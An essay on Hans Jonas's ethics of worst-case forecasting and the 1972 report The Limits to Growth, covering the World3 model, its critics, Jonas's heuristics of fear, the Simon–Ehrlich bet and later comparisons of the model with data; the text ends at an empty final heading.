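# Hans Jonas, The Limits to Growth and the ethics of worst-case forecasts

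## The Limits to Growth and the forecasts of the 1970s

Hans Jonas (1903–1993) was a German-born Jewish philosopher who left Germany in 1933 and taught at the New School for Social Research in New York from 1955. In 1979 he published *Das Prinzip Verantwortung*, which appeared in English in 1984 as *The Imperative of Responsibility*. The book is about what people now living owe to future generations, and it reached a far larger public in West Germany than moral philosophy usually does. Jonas held that where the existence of humanity is at stake, a forecast of disaster should count for more than a forecast of benefit. By then there were many forecasts of disaster. The biologist Paul Ehrlich had warned of mass famine in *The Population Bomb* (1968), and fellow biologist Barry Commoner had warned of ecological breakdown in *The Closing Circle* (1971). U Thant, then Secretary-General of the United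 Nations, said in 1969 that its members had perhaps ten years left to act together on arms, the environment and population. The best-known forecast came from a computer model at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1972.

*The Limits to Growth* (Meadows, Meadows and colleagues, 1972) was a report to its sponsor, the Club of Rome, written for general readers by Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows, Jørgen Randers and William Behrens. The Club grew out of a meeting in Rome in April 1968, where Aurelio Peccei, an Italian industrial manager affiliated with Fiat and Olivetti, brought together thirty scientists, economists, industrialists and civil servants. By 1972 it was an informal association of about seventy members, none of them in public office. The Club wanted to know how the world's large problems affect one another, and in 1970 Jay Forrester, an engineer at MIT, offered its members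 a way to find out. He had founded system dynamics, a method of simulating how quantities push each other up or down over time. A team under Dennis Meadows enlarged Forrester's prototype with money from the Volkswagen Foundation, and *The Limits to Growth* presented the results.

### How World3 works

*The Limits to Growth* is based on World3, a model of five linked quantities from 1900 to 2100: population, food, industrial capital, pollution and the stock of non-renewable resources. Each is a world total or average. The model leaves out countries, trade and politics, and it treats all metals and fuels as one resource.

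Population and capital grow exponentially, that is, by a percentage of what is already there. More people have more children, and more factories make more of the machines used in new factories. World population was growing at 2.1% a year in 1970, a rate that doubles it in 33 years; industrial output was growing at about 7%, which doubles it in ten. Food shortages, pollution and dwindling resources slow this growth. If food per person falls, more people die. Pollution shortens lives and lowers harvests, and as resources dwindle, each further ton is harder to get.

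Population and industry overshoot their limit and crash in World3 because the brakes on growth act late. Without the delay, they could slow down as they neared the limit and settle just beneath it. A child takes about fifteen years to become a parent, and some carcinogens take up to twenty to cause symptoms. Meadows and colleagues gave the example of the insecticide DDT. If the world had begun cutting its use in 1970 and reached zero in 2000, the amount in fish would still have risen for more than ten years and would not have returned to its 1970 level until 1995. Such a lag does little harm in a slow-growing economy, but if the economy doubles every decade, the damage people see today was caused when it was much smaller.

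The standard run is the scenario with no great change in human values or in how the economy has worked since 1900. Meadows and colleagues gave it enough resources for 250 years at the 1970 rate of use. Miners take the rich and accessible ores first and then move to poorer ones, which need more machinery per ton. Turner (2008) reports in *A Comparison of the Limits to Growth with Thirty Years of Reality* that extraction in the model takes 5% of industrial capital until nearly half the resource is gone, and 60% by the time only a quarter remains, which leaves 40% for other uses.

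Output shrinks accordingly, and so does the investment that replaces worn-out plant. Once investment falls below depreciation, the capital stock contracts. Farming declines with it, because harvests by then depend on fertiliser, pesticides and fuel. Health services decline next. Population keeps rising for a while because so many young people have yet to have children, but then hunger and the lack of medical care raise the death rate. *The Limits to Growth* calls this overshoot and collapse. The Club of Rome's *Data check on the world model that forecast global collapse* (2021) uses "collapse" in a limited sense, to mean that later generations are much worse off than earlier ones, not that humankind dies out.

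To test the obvious objection that there may be more ore in the ground, Meadows and colleagues doubled the resources in their model. They then removed further obstacles to growth by technical means, mostly from the simulated year 1975 onwards.

| Assumptions | What ends growth |
|---|---|
| Standard run | Depletion of resources |
| Resources doubled | Pollution |
| Resources doubled, and recycling cuts the need for new material to a quarter | Pollution |
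| The same, with pollution per unit of output cut to a quarter | Shortage of food, as farmland runs out |
| The same, with crop yields doubled | Pollution, because industry has grown fourfold |
| Perfect birth control in place of the higher yields | Shortage of food, about 20 years later |
| Higher yields and perfect birth control together | Eroded land, scarce resources and pollution at once, before 2100 |

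Doubling the resources makes pollution the cause of the collapse but leaves its course much the same. Industry grows for a few more years, uses up much of the extra stock, and produces more pollution than the environment can absorb.

The stabilised scenarios add deliberate limits on growth. In the first successful one, births equal deaths from 1975 and investment equals depreciation from 1990. Resource use and pollution per unit of output fall to a quarter of their 1970 values, people prefer education and health care to more goods, machines last longer, and farmers get capital for food and soil even where this is unprofitable. Average income then levels off at about half the American average of the early 1970s. A looser version also avoids collapse. It assumes fully effective birth control, a desired family size of two children, and industrial output per person held near its 1975 level. When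 the same policies are delayed until 2000, the model's world uses as much of its resources in the 25 years of waiting as it would otherwise have used in 125.

### The reserve arithmetic

Much of the report's later reputation rests on one table, which has little to do with World3. It lists nineteen minerals and fuels with their known reserves, and estimates how long each would last. The usual estimate divides reserves by current yearly use, giving a number of years s. Meadows and colleagues objected that use was growing. Suppose the world uses an amount U this year and use grows at a rate r. Total use over the next T years is then U(e^(rT) − 1)/r. Reserves are sU, so they run out when the two are equal, which gives

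T = ln(rs + 1)/r.

For petroleum, the table gives s = 31 years and an average growth rate of 3.9%. Then rs is 1.21, the logarithm of 2.21 is 0.79, and dividing by 0.039 gives about 20 years. With five times the reserves, s becomes 155 and the oil lasts about 50 years. The extra oil therefore lasts about 30 years at 3.9% growth, instead of the 124 years it would have lasted at constant use.

The formula is correct, but it gives the date when a resource will run out only if use keeps growing at the same rate until then and "known reserves" are the right quantity to use. Neither assumption is plausible. Known reserves are what companies have found and can extract at a profit, so they grow with exploration and rising prices. The Limits to Growth recognizes that the formula is too simple. For chromium, which would last some 400 years at constant use, the formula gives 95 years. A separate model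 in the book, in which rising costs make people use less chromium and switch to other metals, gives 125. Doubling the reserves in that model adds 20 years.

### What the report predicted, and when

The first conclusion of The Limits to Growth was that if the present trends in population, industry, pollution, food and resource depletion continued unchanged, growth would reach its limits within a hundred years, which means by 2072. The most probable result would be a sudden and uncontrollable decline in population and industrial capacity. In the standard run, growth lasts into the early decades of the 21st century and the collapse comes around the middle of the century, although many people believe that the report forecast a collapse by 2000. Even these dates are approximate, since the report left the vertical scales off its graphs and called the exact timing "not meaningful".

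Turner traced the mistake through newspapers, textbooks and a 2002 publication of the United Nations Environment Programme. Some critics took the shorter lifetimes from the reserve table and ignored the next column, which assumes five times the reserves. Resilience's *Revisiting The Limits to Growth* quotes a *Foreign Affairs* article claiming that the Club of Rome had announced that 550 billion barrels of oil remained and would be gone by 1990. The table lists 455 billion barrels, and 1990 is 1970 plus the twenty years given by the formula.

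Still, the mistake had some basis, because Meadows and colleagues did attach some warnings to the year 2000. They expected around 7 billion people by then unless death rates rose sharply, and a "desperate land shortage" before then if population growth and the land needed per person stayed the same. The table also showed gold running out in nine years.

Defenders of the report have always said that it contains scenarios, not forecasts. A scenario is a claim that if A happens, B will follow, so it is wrong only if A happens and B does not. Someone who makes a forecast also claims that A will happen. The standard run is a scenario in this sense, and if the world had changed course in 1975 and escaped collapse, that would not have refuted it. The Limits to Growth insists on the distinction, stating that "none of these computer outputs is a prediction".

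*The Limits to Growth* did not keep to this very well. The same page concludes that growth followed by collapse is the basic behaviour of the world system, however many technical improvements are made. The only condition left was that people did not deliberately stop growth, and in 1972 hardly any government meant to stop it. A conditional statement is in practice a forecast when nearly everyone expects its condition to be met. *Von Unsinn bis Untergang*, Hahn's (2006) history of the book's West German reception, recounts a complaint made at the time by Steffen Harbordt, a social scientist who had spent four weeks with the MIT team. He objected that the book disclaimed exact figures and dates yet offered its results as a basis for political decisions. The complaint is fair, because vague dates make it harder for anyone to show that the warning was wrong.

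### The first objections

Economists were the angriest readers. Henry Wallich of Yale called the book irresponsible nonsense in *Newsweek* in March 1972. He agreed that growth could not go on for ever, but thought that technology would deal with the problems if growth continued, and that stopping early would leave billions of people in permanent poverty. The energy scholar Vaclav Smil, irritated for another reason, recalled in *Limits to Growth Revisited* (Smil 2005) his surprise at the fuss over a book so full of truisms, such as that material consumption cannot grow exponentially for long. Hardly anyone disputed this. People disagreed about whether the limits would be reached within a century, and whether they would be noticed in time.

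The most thorough critique came from the University of Sussex, where Sam Cole, Christopher Freeman, Marie Jahoda and Keith Pavitt edited *Models of Doom* (1973). The Sussex group reran the model but let available resources and pollution control improve by a small percentage every year. With enough such progress, the collapse was postponed indefinitely. *The Limits to Growth* mostly represents a technical advance as a single step, such as a cut in pollution to a quarter, and industry growing at 7% a year cancels such a cut in twenty years. An improvement that compounds can keep pace with growth for as long as the improvement continues. The outcome therefore depended on an assumption about future invention that nobody in 1973 could check.

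William Nordhaus, also at Yale, criticized Forrester's prototype in a paper that year subtitled "Measurement Without Data". He argued that Forrester had not tested his relationships against evidence, and that the model left out technical progress, new discoveries and a price system that would shift buyers from scarce materials to plentiful ones. Forrester and two colleagues replied that Nordhaus had judged single equations in isolation from the rest of the model. The objection about prices applies less directly to the report, whose team had studied substitution in separate work on chromium. But World3 itself has no markets in which a shortage could raise a price and change what people buy.

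In a commentary printed with the report, the Club's executive committee argued that new technologies would probably come too late and would only delay the crisis, and that new deposits would only postpone shortages. It did admit that a few extra decades might give people time to find remedies, which is most of what the economists were claiming. Meadows and colleagues responded to complaints about poor data by arguing that the pattern of feedback loops matters far more than the numbers, because changing the figures moves the date of a collapse but seldom prevents it. That is a good answer to critics who doubt the size of the ore reserves, but it doesn't answer the Sussex group, who had changed how the system behaves over time. In their reply to Sussex, Meadows and colleagues attributed the disagreement to two views of humanity, one as a species set apart from nature by its ingenuity and the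 other as a species bound by natural limits like any other. They saw no objective way to decide between them.

### The report in West Germany

Germans who bought Jonas's book in 1979 had already seen a similar debate seven years earlier, over *The Limits to Growth*. Its German edition came out in May 1972, and according to Hahn every national newspaper covered it and hardly any made light of it. Interest had begun so early that the Volkswagen Foundation, which had paid for the research, was answering enquiries with newspaper cuttings. In January 1973 the publisher sent a free copy to every subscriber of the magazine *Bild der Wissenschaft*.

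The computer had a good deal to do with this. Robert Jungk, a well-known writer on the future, recommended the book but asked whether anyone would have taken the Club so seriously without the computer. Eduard Pestel, an engineer on the Club's executive committee, admitted at a public discussion in Mainz in September 1972 that about a third of the data for the model's relationships was plucked out of the air, another third was tolerably well supported, and only the last third was firmly established.

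Politicians praised the warning in The Limits to Growth but rejected zero economic growth as the remedy. Chancellor Willy Brandt said in June 1972 that the study had very impressively shown how population, pollution and the use of raw materials are connected, but that a call for zero growth must sound like mockery to poor countries. He wanted to redirect growth. The Social Democrat Hans Apel thought no government on earth could lead its people into a "stationary society of poverty". Hans-Dietrich Genscher, the interior minister, instead proposed zero growth in the burden on the environment.

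Jungk had already drawn a moral conclusion from the new interest in forecasting. He wrote in 1972 that those who study the future must be "defenders of the unborn".

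## What Jonas took from the forecasts

Jonas's book contains very little to support the claim, often made by commentators, that *The Limits to Growth* prompted it. A typical example is Coconote's *Hans Jonas' "The Principle of Responsibility" and Ecological Ethics*, a set of lecture notes that lists the 1972 study as an influence without giving evidence. The claim is still plausible, since Jonas was writing for a public that had argued about the report for years.

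Jonas never cites *The Limits to Growth* or its authors in the endnotes to *Принцип відповідальності* (Jonas 2001), the complete Ukrainian translation, though the notes fill fifteen pages and cite Kant, Marx, Max Weber and Bertolt Brecht. He also doesn't name the report in his preface, in his discussion of forecasting in chapter 2, in chapter 5, where he describes a coming collapse, or in his survey of natural limits in chapter 6. He does make some topical references. In chapter 5 he credits Malthus with first noticing the ecological law that stops one species from outgrowing the rest, and he attacks China's conduct at the 1974 population conference in Bucharest. The survey's only endnote on a matter of fact concerns an American president's plan to get a fifth of the country's energy from solar and related sources by 2000. Otherwise Jonas explains that the public is already discussing these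 questions widely, so it is enough to recall what everybody knows. He could have written the survey after studying the report or after only reading the newspapers.

The dates also give the claim little support. *Technology and Responsibility* (Jonas, 1972), his first essay on the theme, appeared in the same year as the report and became the basis of chapter 1. That chapter opens with a chorus from Sophocles' *Antigone* in praise of human cleverness. Jonas argues that earlier ethics dealt only with people living at the same time, because nature seemed too large for anyone to damage, and that modern technology has changed this. His argument does not depend on whether oil is about to run out. So the report probably did not give him his subject. It may still have affected what he wrote about forecasts, because chapter 2 grew out of an essay from 1976.

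Chapter 2 also has the nearest thing to an allusion to World3, a remark that society and the biosphere are too complex for any calculation, even by computer. If Jonas had the model in mind, he was dismissing it.

These parts of the book therefore contain no documented borrowing from the report, but they share a theme with it. In chapter 5 Jonas describes two successes of technology that together become a danger. Output per person rises, so each person takes more from the environment, and the population grows, so there are more people taking. A population of constant size could at some point decide that it had enough, but a growing one must always demand more. Eventually people plunder the planet merely to survive, until it can no longer supply them, and mass death and mass killing follow. Jonas could not imagine how the survivors would begin again. This is recognisably overshoot and collapse,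 although Ehrlich and Commoner had issued similar warnings before the report came out.

Jonas also worried about a wider range of dangers than the Club of Rome did. The publisher's description of *The Imperative of Responsibility* lists nuclear war and genetic engineering alongside "ecological ravage". Neither depends on a shortage, and genetic engineering might leave humanity alive but changed into something Jonas would not have wanted to preserve.

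### The heuristics of fear

Jonas begins chapter 2 with a division of labour. Philosophers have to establish what people owe to the future, and politicians have to decide what to do about it. Between the two he wants a science, which he calls comparative futurology, that works out the probable or possible effects of present technology. Jonas argues that philosophers need this science too, because without a picture of what could go wrong they will not discover what is worth protecting.

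Jonas argues that people recognise evils more easily than goods and disagree about them less. Few would think to praise health if they had never seen illness, or peace if they had never heard of war. In an endnote, he compares his wish for a tasty meal every day with his wish for his child to be healthy. How strongly he feels each wish would be a poor guide to which matters more, since he gets hungry every day but nothing reminds him of his child's health while the child is well. He learns which matters more when he has reason to fear for the child.

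Jonas calls this the heuristics of fear, in which people imagine losing something in order to learn that they value it. He treats fear as the start of an inquiry that other kinds of reasoning have to finish. He does not claim that whatever people fear most is the greatest evil, or that its opposite is the greatest good.

The technological disasters in question have never happened, so nobody has learned from them. Jonas therefore sets two duties. People must form an idea of the distant harm their actions may do, and they must let that idea move them. The second seems an odd duty, since people do not normally choose to be afraid. Thomas Hobbes could base his political philosophy on the fear of violent death because that fear overcomes everyone. The fate of people in the far future does not affect us in this way, as they are neither ourselves nor anyone we love. Jonas concedes this, and asks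 people to adopt fear deliberately, as an attitude.

### Two jobs for forecasts

Jonas uses forecasts for two purposes and holds them to a different standard for each. When the aim is to discover principles, a disaster only has to be possible. The reasoning takes the form "if people do this, that may follow", and it depends on the content of the picture rather than its probability. Jonas compares it to serious science fiction and gives Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* as an example. Readers can recognize what they would hate to lose in Huxley's world without thinking that world likely.

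Mere possibility is not enough to guide policy. A government that acts on a distant forecast asks people to give up a near and fairly certain benefit for something remote and doubtful. They can reply that a better outcome is just as possible, and then everyone picks the forecast that suits their interests or decides to wait and see. Jonas calls this the weakest point of his whole system and admits that the best principles could go unused until it was too late.

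Jonas did not expect better science to make long-range forecasts reliable soon, because forecasting a technology's effects over generations takes far more knowledge than making it work. He adds that society and the biosphere are complex, that people are full of surprises, and that nobody can predict future inventions. The Sussex critics of World3 had also insisted that invention is uncertain, but they took this as a reason to doubt the projected collapse, while Jonas took it as a reason for caution.

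### Why the bad forecast comes first

If long-range forecasts will always be uncertain, an ethics of the future needs a rule for acting under uncertainty. Jonas proposes that in matters with apocalyptic potential, people should give more weight to forecasts of harm than to forecasts of benefit. Someone who thought the disaster fairly improbable could still accept this rule, because it is about how to decide, not which outcome is likelier. Jonas gives three reasons for it.

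One of Jonas's reasons for giving more weight to bad forecasts is that an experiment with an unknown outcome is more likely to fail than succeed, just as a shot has many more ways to miss a target than to hit it. People can accept many failures in small matters for the sake of a rare success, but few in large matters, and hardly any where the foundations of human existence are at risk. Evolution can work by blind trials because it moves in small steps and never risks everything at once. Modern technology combines many of these steps into a single large one, which leaves no time to correct mistakes. Jonas thinks planning ahead does not solve this, because a period that is very short for evolution is still far too long for people to foresee.

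Technical development also gathers its own momentum. People start it for some immediate purpose, and it then carries them beyond anything they had planned. They are free to take the first step, but the later ones depend on it. Jonas concludes that they should be most careful at the beginning, while they can still turn back. For him, a threat must be well founded enough that fearing it is not a mere phobia, but it then outweighs equally well-founded hopes.

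The remaining reason is that what exists is already worth keeping. Jonas denies that humanity is in the position of somebody with nothing to lose, who may reasonably gamble on any change. He argues that evolution has given human beings the ability to judge what is true and what is good, and that an inheritance that includes this ability cannot be altogether bad. If those who want to remake human nature call the product of evolution inadequate, they are not entitled to trust their own plans, because they are products of evolution too. If they do trust their judgement, they have approved the nature it came from. In an endnote he traces the argument to Descartes, who asked whether a mind made by a deceitful creator could trust itself.

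Jonas answered the charge of pessimism by saying that the greater pessimists are those who think so little of the present world that they would risk it for a possible improvement.

### The wager

Jonas bases the rule on a moral principle, which he reaches by asking what a person may stake in a bet. His first answer is that nobody may stake what belongs to someone else. Taken strictly, this would forbid nearly all action, because almost anything a person does affects others. So he rules out only reckless stakes, and then asks whether a person may stake everything other people have, including their lives.

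Jonas holds that no one may risk the existence of a nation for private gain. A statesman may sometimes risk it, in a war for example, to save the nation from an intolerable fate. He may not do so to make the nation splendid, since people can live without the greatest good but not with the greatest evil. In Jonas's view, people mostly develop technology to improve on what they have and only rarely to escape from something unbearable, so necessity does not usually excuse the risks.

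Jonas adds that even in an emergency, no action may ever stake the existence or the essence of humanity as a whole. He argues that a statesman who gambles with one nation knows that humanity will go on if the gamble fails, and can hope that the people he acts for would agree with him. But nobody can presume that future people would agree to their own non-existence, or to a life unfit for human beings. Jonas is willing to discuss whether an individual has a right to suicide, but he is certain that humanity has no such right.

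The word "essence" is important here. According to the English summary of *Hans Jonas' Ethik der Verantwortung* (Theis 2019), the book's main commandment is to act so that the effects are "compatible with the permanency of true life on earth", and survival alone would not satisfy that.

Jonas compares his principle with arguments by Descartes and Pascal. Descartes treated everything doubtful as false in order to reach certain knowledge, while Jonas treats a doubtful disaster as certain in order to reach a safe decision, as long as the disaster is possible and of the right kind. Pascal argued that a person who gives up brief earthly pleasures for a chance of eternal bliss risks little and may gain something infinite. Jonas objects that even a brief life is infinitely valuable compared with nothing, so Pascal's believer may also lose something infinite. Jonas's own wager forbids staking everything,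 whatever the possible gain, and rests on a duty to keep humanity in existence, whereas Pascal appealed to self-interest.

### Jonas's own forecasts

Jonas had a low opinion of long-range forecasting, but he made a fair number of forecasts himself. Most of them are in chapter 6, where he criticises Ernst Bloch (1885–1977), the German Marxist philosopher who wrote *The Principle of Hope*. Bloch looked forward to a classless society of leisure, in which machines did the work and technology rebuilt the planet to supply everyone. He imagined artificial fertiliser and artificial light raising harvests a thousandfold. Jonas wanted to show that the earth could not bear this, whoever owned the factories. His task differed from that of Meadows and colleagues, who asked what would happen if the world went on as before. Jonas only had to show that abundance for all was out of reach, so he did not need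 a date of collapse and did not give one.

Jonas starts with food. World population was 4.2 billion when he wrote, and he expected it to level off at two or three times that number after one or two generations. Farmers would need ever more artificial fertiliser just to feed people at the existing, far from ideal level. He lists the damage already visible from intensive farming: poisoned lakes and coastal waters, soil turned salty by irrigation, erosion where farmers had ploughed up virgin land, and changes in the climate from felling forests. He was sure there was a limit well short of Bloch's paradise.

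Jonas differs sharply from the report on raw materials. In World3's standard run, depletion ends growth, but Jonas calls the minerals in the earth's crust practically inexhaustible. He thinks people can exhaust only the deposits near the surface, while deeper or thinner ones take more and more energy to extract and refine. He therefore asks where the energy would come from and what using it would do to the planet, and goes through the possible sources in turn.

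| Source of energy | The limit Jonas saw |
|---|---|
| Coal, oil and gas | Already running out at existing rates of use; burning them warms the climate |
| Hydropower | About 5% of American needs, a share it could at best keep as demand grew |
| Sunlight, wind and ocean temperature differences | Clean and lasting, but able to cover only part of the demand |
| Nuclear fission | Waste that stays dangerous for thousands of years; limited uranium; plutonium that terrorists might use |
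| Nuclear fusion | Not yet available; practically unlimited fuel, but its waste heat would warm the planet |

In his passage on fossil fuels, Jonas described the greenhouse effect, in which carbon dioxide from burning fuel lets sunlight in but keeps heat from escaping. He expected that continued burning would raise the world's temperature, and that this could melt the polar ice and flood large areas of land. He did not know whether the process had begun, but thought some signs made it quite likely. He warned that a few centuries of carefree industrial consumption might alter conditions on earth for thousands of years.

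Fusion is the hardest case for Jonas because it would seem to remove both the shortage of fuel and the carbon dioxide. His answer comes from thermodynamics. All the energy people use, whether to drive machines, make fertiliser or feed their bodies, ends up as heat in the surroundings. If a much larger population used much more energy per head, the warming could match that of the greenhouse effect, and no invention could prevent it, just as none could produce perpetual motion. The physical point is sound, but whether it matters depends on the quantities, and Jonas does not say how much energy use would be too much. He still called fusion a most desirable gift, if people used it with restraint.

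Jonas's picture is closer to the World3 runs with extra resources than to the standard run, because in it the side effects of production stop growth before materials run out. His boldest forecast is that the larger future population could not copy the wasteful way of life of the rich countries without harmful consequences, even with new sources of energy.

Jonas and the MIT team differed more on method. Jonas wrote that a philosopher can only listen to the scientists on these matters, and that the scientists had no firm results to offer. He thought numerical forecasts were uncertain even within single fields, and that no one could yet combine them into one ecological whole, and perhaps no one ever could. The MIT team attempted this with World3. Jonas wanted a new science of how all these factors interact, but he suspected that the task might always be beyond it and that people would have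 to make do with caution.

Jonas still asked for large sacrifices. He wrote that developed countries would have to consume less so that poor ones could have more, voluntarily if possible and under compulsion if necessary. In chapter 5 he doubted that democracies, which attend mainly to present interests, could impose this, and he considered whether a communist dictatorship might do it better. He saw some advantages in theory, such as the power to take unpopular measures and a habit of austerity. But he judged existing communist states to be as devoted to industrial growth as their rivals, and he thought liberal government morally superior. He also considered whether leaders might have to deceive the public by presenting a policy based on fear as one based on hope, though he thought people might be able to bear the truth.

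## How the forecasts have fared

The warnings about raw materials were the least accurate. A table in *The Limits to Growth* put known oil reserves at 455 billion barrels. The world has since burnt well over a trillion barrels, and known reserves now stand at about 1.7 trillion. The same table implied that gold would run out in nine years, but mines now produce more than twice as much each year as they did in 1970.

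People also live longer and eat better. By United Nations estimates, life expectancy rose from about 56 years in 1970 to 73 in 2023. Food supplies grew from roughly 2,400 kilocalories per person per day to nearly 3,000, while the population more than doubled. The mass famines that Ehrlich expected in the 1970s did not come, and neither did the "desperate land shortage" that the report had tied to the year 2000, mainly because farmers got more food from each hectare. All this counts heavily against Ehrlich but less against the standard run, in which the world economy is still growing in 2000.

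### The Simon–Ehrlich bet

The economist Julian Simon thought that human ingenuity would overcome shortages, and he challenged Ehrlich to bet against this view. They bet on the inflation-adjusted prices of copper, chrome, nickel, tin and tungsten from September 1980 to September 1990 (Marketplace, 2025). Ehrlich would win if prices rose, and Simon if they fell. The stake was a notional $1,000 worth of metal. According to Human Progress, the scientists John Holdren and John Harte joined Ehrlich's side.

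All five prices fell. Pooley and Tupy (2020), in *The Simon–Ehrlich bet re‐examined*, put the fall for the whole basket at 36%. Ehrlich's side paid $576.07, more than 36% of $1,000, because the bet was settled in 1990 dollars and American consumer prices had risen by nearly 60% over the decade.

Simon was lucky in his decade. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2009), in *Luck or Skill?*, followed the price of the same basket from 1900 to 2007 and found that Ehrlich would have won most ten-year bets, and by a wide margin. Pooley and Tupy found that Simon would have won 69.9% of the time, but only after leaving out war years. That exclusion is defensible, since wars raise metal prices for reasons unrelated to population. But recessions lower prices for equally unrelated reasons, and one began in the United States just before the bet ended. Pooley and Tupy also found that the basket's "time price",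 the number of hours people must work to buy it, fell by 87.2% over 119 years, but a time price can fall simply because wages have risen.

The choice of starting year affects the result even over very long periods. Kirchner, in *The Simon-Ehrlich wager over 124 years*, leaves out tungsten and finds that only copper and chromium cost more in 2024 than in 1980, after inflation. Between 1900 and 2024, only copper and nickel became cheaper. The economist David Jacks observes that commodity booms occur every few decades, and that each time people conclude the world is running out of raw materials. Simon and Ehrlich made their bet near the end of such a boom.

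The bet was a poor test of World3. In the model's standard run, more than two-thirds of nonrenewable resources remain in 2000, so extraction is not yet expensive and one would expect metals to be cheap in 1990.

### Comparisons with the data

Defenders of the report rely mostly on three studies. Turner compared three of its scenarios with data for 1970 to 2000: the standard run, one with many technical improvements, and a stabilised one. He started in 1970 because Meadows and colleagues had adjusted the model to match earlier history. The standard run came closest. By 2000 it was about 5% off for food per person, and about 15% off for industrial output per person and for pollution, which Turner measured by the rise in carbon dioxide. In the other two scenarios, food and services were too high, and pollution was less than half the actual level.

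The match was less impressive for some other quantities. World3 got population right because its birth and death rates were both too high and the errors cancelled out. For resources, Turner assumed that metals would not run short and counted only fuels. Estimates of the share still in the ground in 2000 ranged from 76% to 91%, so they do little to distinguish the scenarios.

Herrington (2021), in *Update to limits to growth*, repeated the exercise with newer data, the 2004 version of World3, and ten quantities instead of eight. She also added the scenario with doubled resources. For each quantity, she counted the closest scenario if it was within 20% of the actual level and 50% of the actual rate of change. She counted all scenarios that tied.

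| Scenario | Times closest | How it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Standard run | 4 | Collapse from depletion |
| Doubled resources | 6 | Collapse from pollution |
| Doubled resources and rapid technical progress | 7 | Moderate decline, as technology becomes costly |
| Stabilised | 3 | Population levels off and welfare stays high |

Two quantities fitted none of the four scenarios. One was food per person, which every scenario put 10 to 15% below its actual level and showed as already falling when it was still rising. This error matters because the model's collapses involve hunger.

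The seven-to-six margin means little, because the two leading scenarios barely differ before 2020, and Herrington warns that a few more years of data could change their order. The technology scenario also fitted best even though one of its main assumptions was wrong. It assumed that pollution emissions would be 10% lower in 2020 than in 2000, but carbon dioxide emissions rose substantially.

Herrington also tested the original 1972 model in her master's thesis, *Update to Limits to Growth*, published under her earlier name as Branderhorst (2020). In Turner's last comparison, in 2014, the standard run had been closest to the data for six quantities and the technology scenario for three. With data available in 2019, the standard run was closest for three and the technology scenario for four.

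Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2023), in *Recalibration of limits to growth*, used a computer to vary 35 of World3's settings, one at a time and over many rounds, to bring the model closer to about fifty years of data on eight quantities. The average error, weighted by how reliable the data were, fell 18%, from 0.332 in the standard run to 0.272. The refitted model still overshoots and collapses between 2024 and 2030, because resources run down. Most quantities peak higher and a few years later than in the standard run, though industrial output peaks earlier.

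The fit got much better for industrial output and pollution but worse for food, resources and human welfare. Some of the new settings are also hard to believe. The delay before pollution takes effect rose from 20 years to 116, and the share of working-age people in the labour force rose from 75% to 102%. A share above 100% is impossible, which suggests that the program was making up for faults elsewhere in the model.

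### Whether a good fit supports the collapse

All three studies mainly test World3 during the period of growth, but the dispute is about what happens afterwards. Two models can produce similar growth and still differ completely in how it ends. Suppose a population P grows at a yearly rate of r(1 − P/K), where K is the largest number its environment can support. P levels off as it approaches K. Now suppose the growth rate depends instead on the population's size thirty years earlier. If r is 3%, the population rises above K and then falls. But at a tenth of K, it grows by about 2.9% a year, compared with 2.7% without the delay. Turner and Herrington both allowed errors of up to 50% in rates of change, so their tests could not have distinguished the two cases at that stage.

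World3's collapse depends on mechanisms that had barely begun to operate by 2000. Extracting resources still took little capital. Pollution had reached two or three times its 1970 level. In World3, that level does almost no harm, and even forty times the 1970 level cuts life expectancy by only 10%. The data up to 2000 are therefore a weak test of these parts of the model. Branderhorst argues that the pollution part is too mild, since a far smaller rise in carbon dioxide would cause a crisis. That may be right, but the evidence for it has to come from climate science, because a good fit for World3 does not support it.

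Turner replied that everything in World3 affects everything else, so a serious flaw in one part should produce errors in several others, and a good match across all the variables is some evidence that the model is sound. It is some evidence about how growth works. But his own population figures show two errors that offset each other, and he accepted that only the collapse itself, or independent knowledge of the thresholds, could fully confirm the model. A useful further test would be whether World3 predicts better than a simple extension of the trends up to 1970. Turner, Herrington and Nebel and colleagues compared it only with other runs of World3.

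Refitting does not solve the problem, because it changes only the numbers in the equations. Nebel and colleagues tried other weights and starting values and got a collapse each time. *The HANDY model with non-renewable resources and societal effects* (2026) notes that supporters of the report have long made a similar point, that most runs end in collapse under varying assumptions. This answers critics who think the result depends on a few badly chosen numbers, but not those who object to the model's design. *The Limits to Growth and Cold War Political Economy* (2026) argues that World3's structure makes every path based on growth, capitalist or socialist, end in collapse. If so, further runs that end in collapse add little evidence.

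The blogger eoinaldo, in *The Limits to Growth and the Return of Models of Doom* (2026), revives an old test of the model's structure. Sam Cole and the mathematician Robert Curnow, of the Sussex group, found that if the model started in 1850 instead of 1900, it collapsed in 1970. Defenders can fairly object that the model wasn't built for the 19th century, when technology was different. The Sussex group's complaint, though, was that technology would also be different in the future, as it will be by 2050.

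In *A New Calculation of Global Trends. Are we Close to Collapse?*, Berndt Warm (2026) reran the newest version of the model, with the settings of Nebel and colleagues, and found that industrial output should have slumped by 2025 at the latest. The slump had not happened. Warm attributed the error to data distorted by the Covid-19 pandemic and raised the initial stock of resources by about a fifth so that modelled industrial output would match the world's production of motor vehicles. This moved the peak to roughly the present. By his reading, industrial output peaked in 2010 in the standard run of 1972, around 2018 in the fuller technical account that followed, and in 2023 in the version by Nebel and colleagues.

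Warm still believes that the world is close to its limits, and he may be right. The report never claimed to predict the date, so a delay of ten or fifteen years does not refute it. But if its defenders add resources to the model whenever a peak fails to appear, no observation could count against it. Nebel and colleagues cited falling welfare and education indices and a higher death rate around 2020 as possible signs of the turn. Those were the pandemic years, and by 2023 world life expectancy had again passed its 2019 level. They also cautioned that their model is valid only for "the rising edge", because people would reorganise their societies in a collapse. This caution is sensible, but it means the model gives very little support for the steep fall.

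### What would settle the matter

The next ten years should test the forecasts better than the last fifty have. Resilience puts the downturn in industrial output in the mid-2020s and the downturn in population in the mid-2030s. Herrington's two best-fitting scenarios both have growth stopping by about 2030. If industrial output and food per person are still rising in 2035, these scenarios will have failed along with the standard run. If both fall for years across most of the world, with no war or pandemic to explain the decline, the critics will have been wrong about a good deal.

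The cause of a decline would matter too. Turner calculated that, if the lower estimates of remaining fuel are right, the standard run's shift of capital into mines and wells would become noticeable around 2030. The share of world investment that goes into extraction is therefore one figure to watch. If pollution causes the decline instead, the effects should appear in harvests and health.

A shrinking population would on its own be weak evidence of the collapse modelled in World3, in which numbers fall because people die early. The United Nations expects world population to peak in the 2080s, though because women are having fewer children. Life expectancy is a better guide than the death rate, which rises as a population ages even when everyone is healthier.

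### Jonas's predictions

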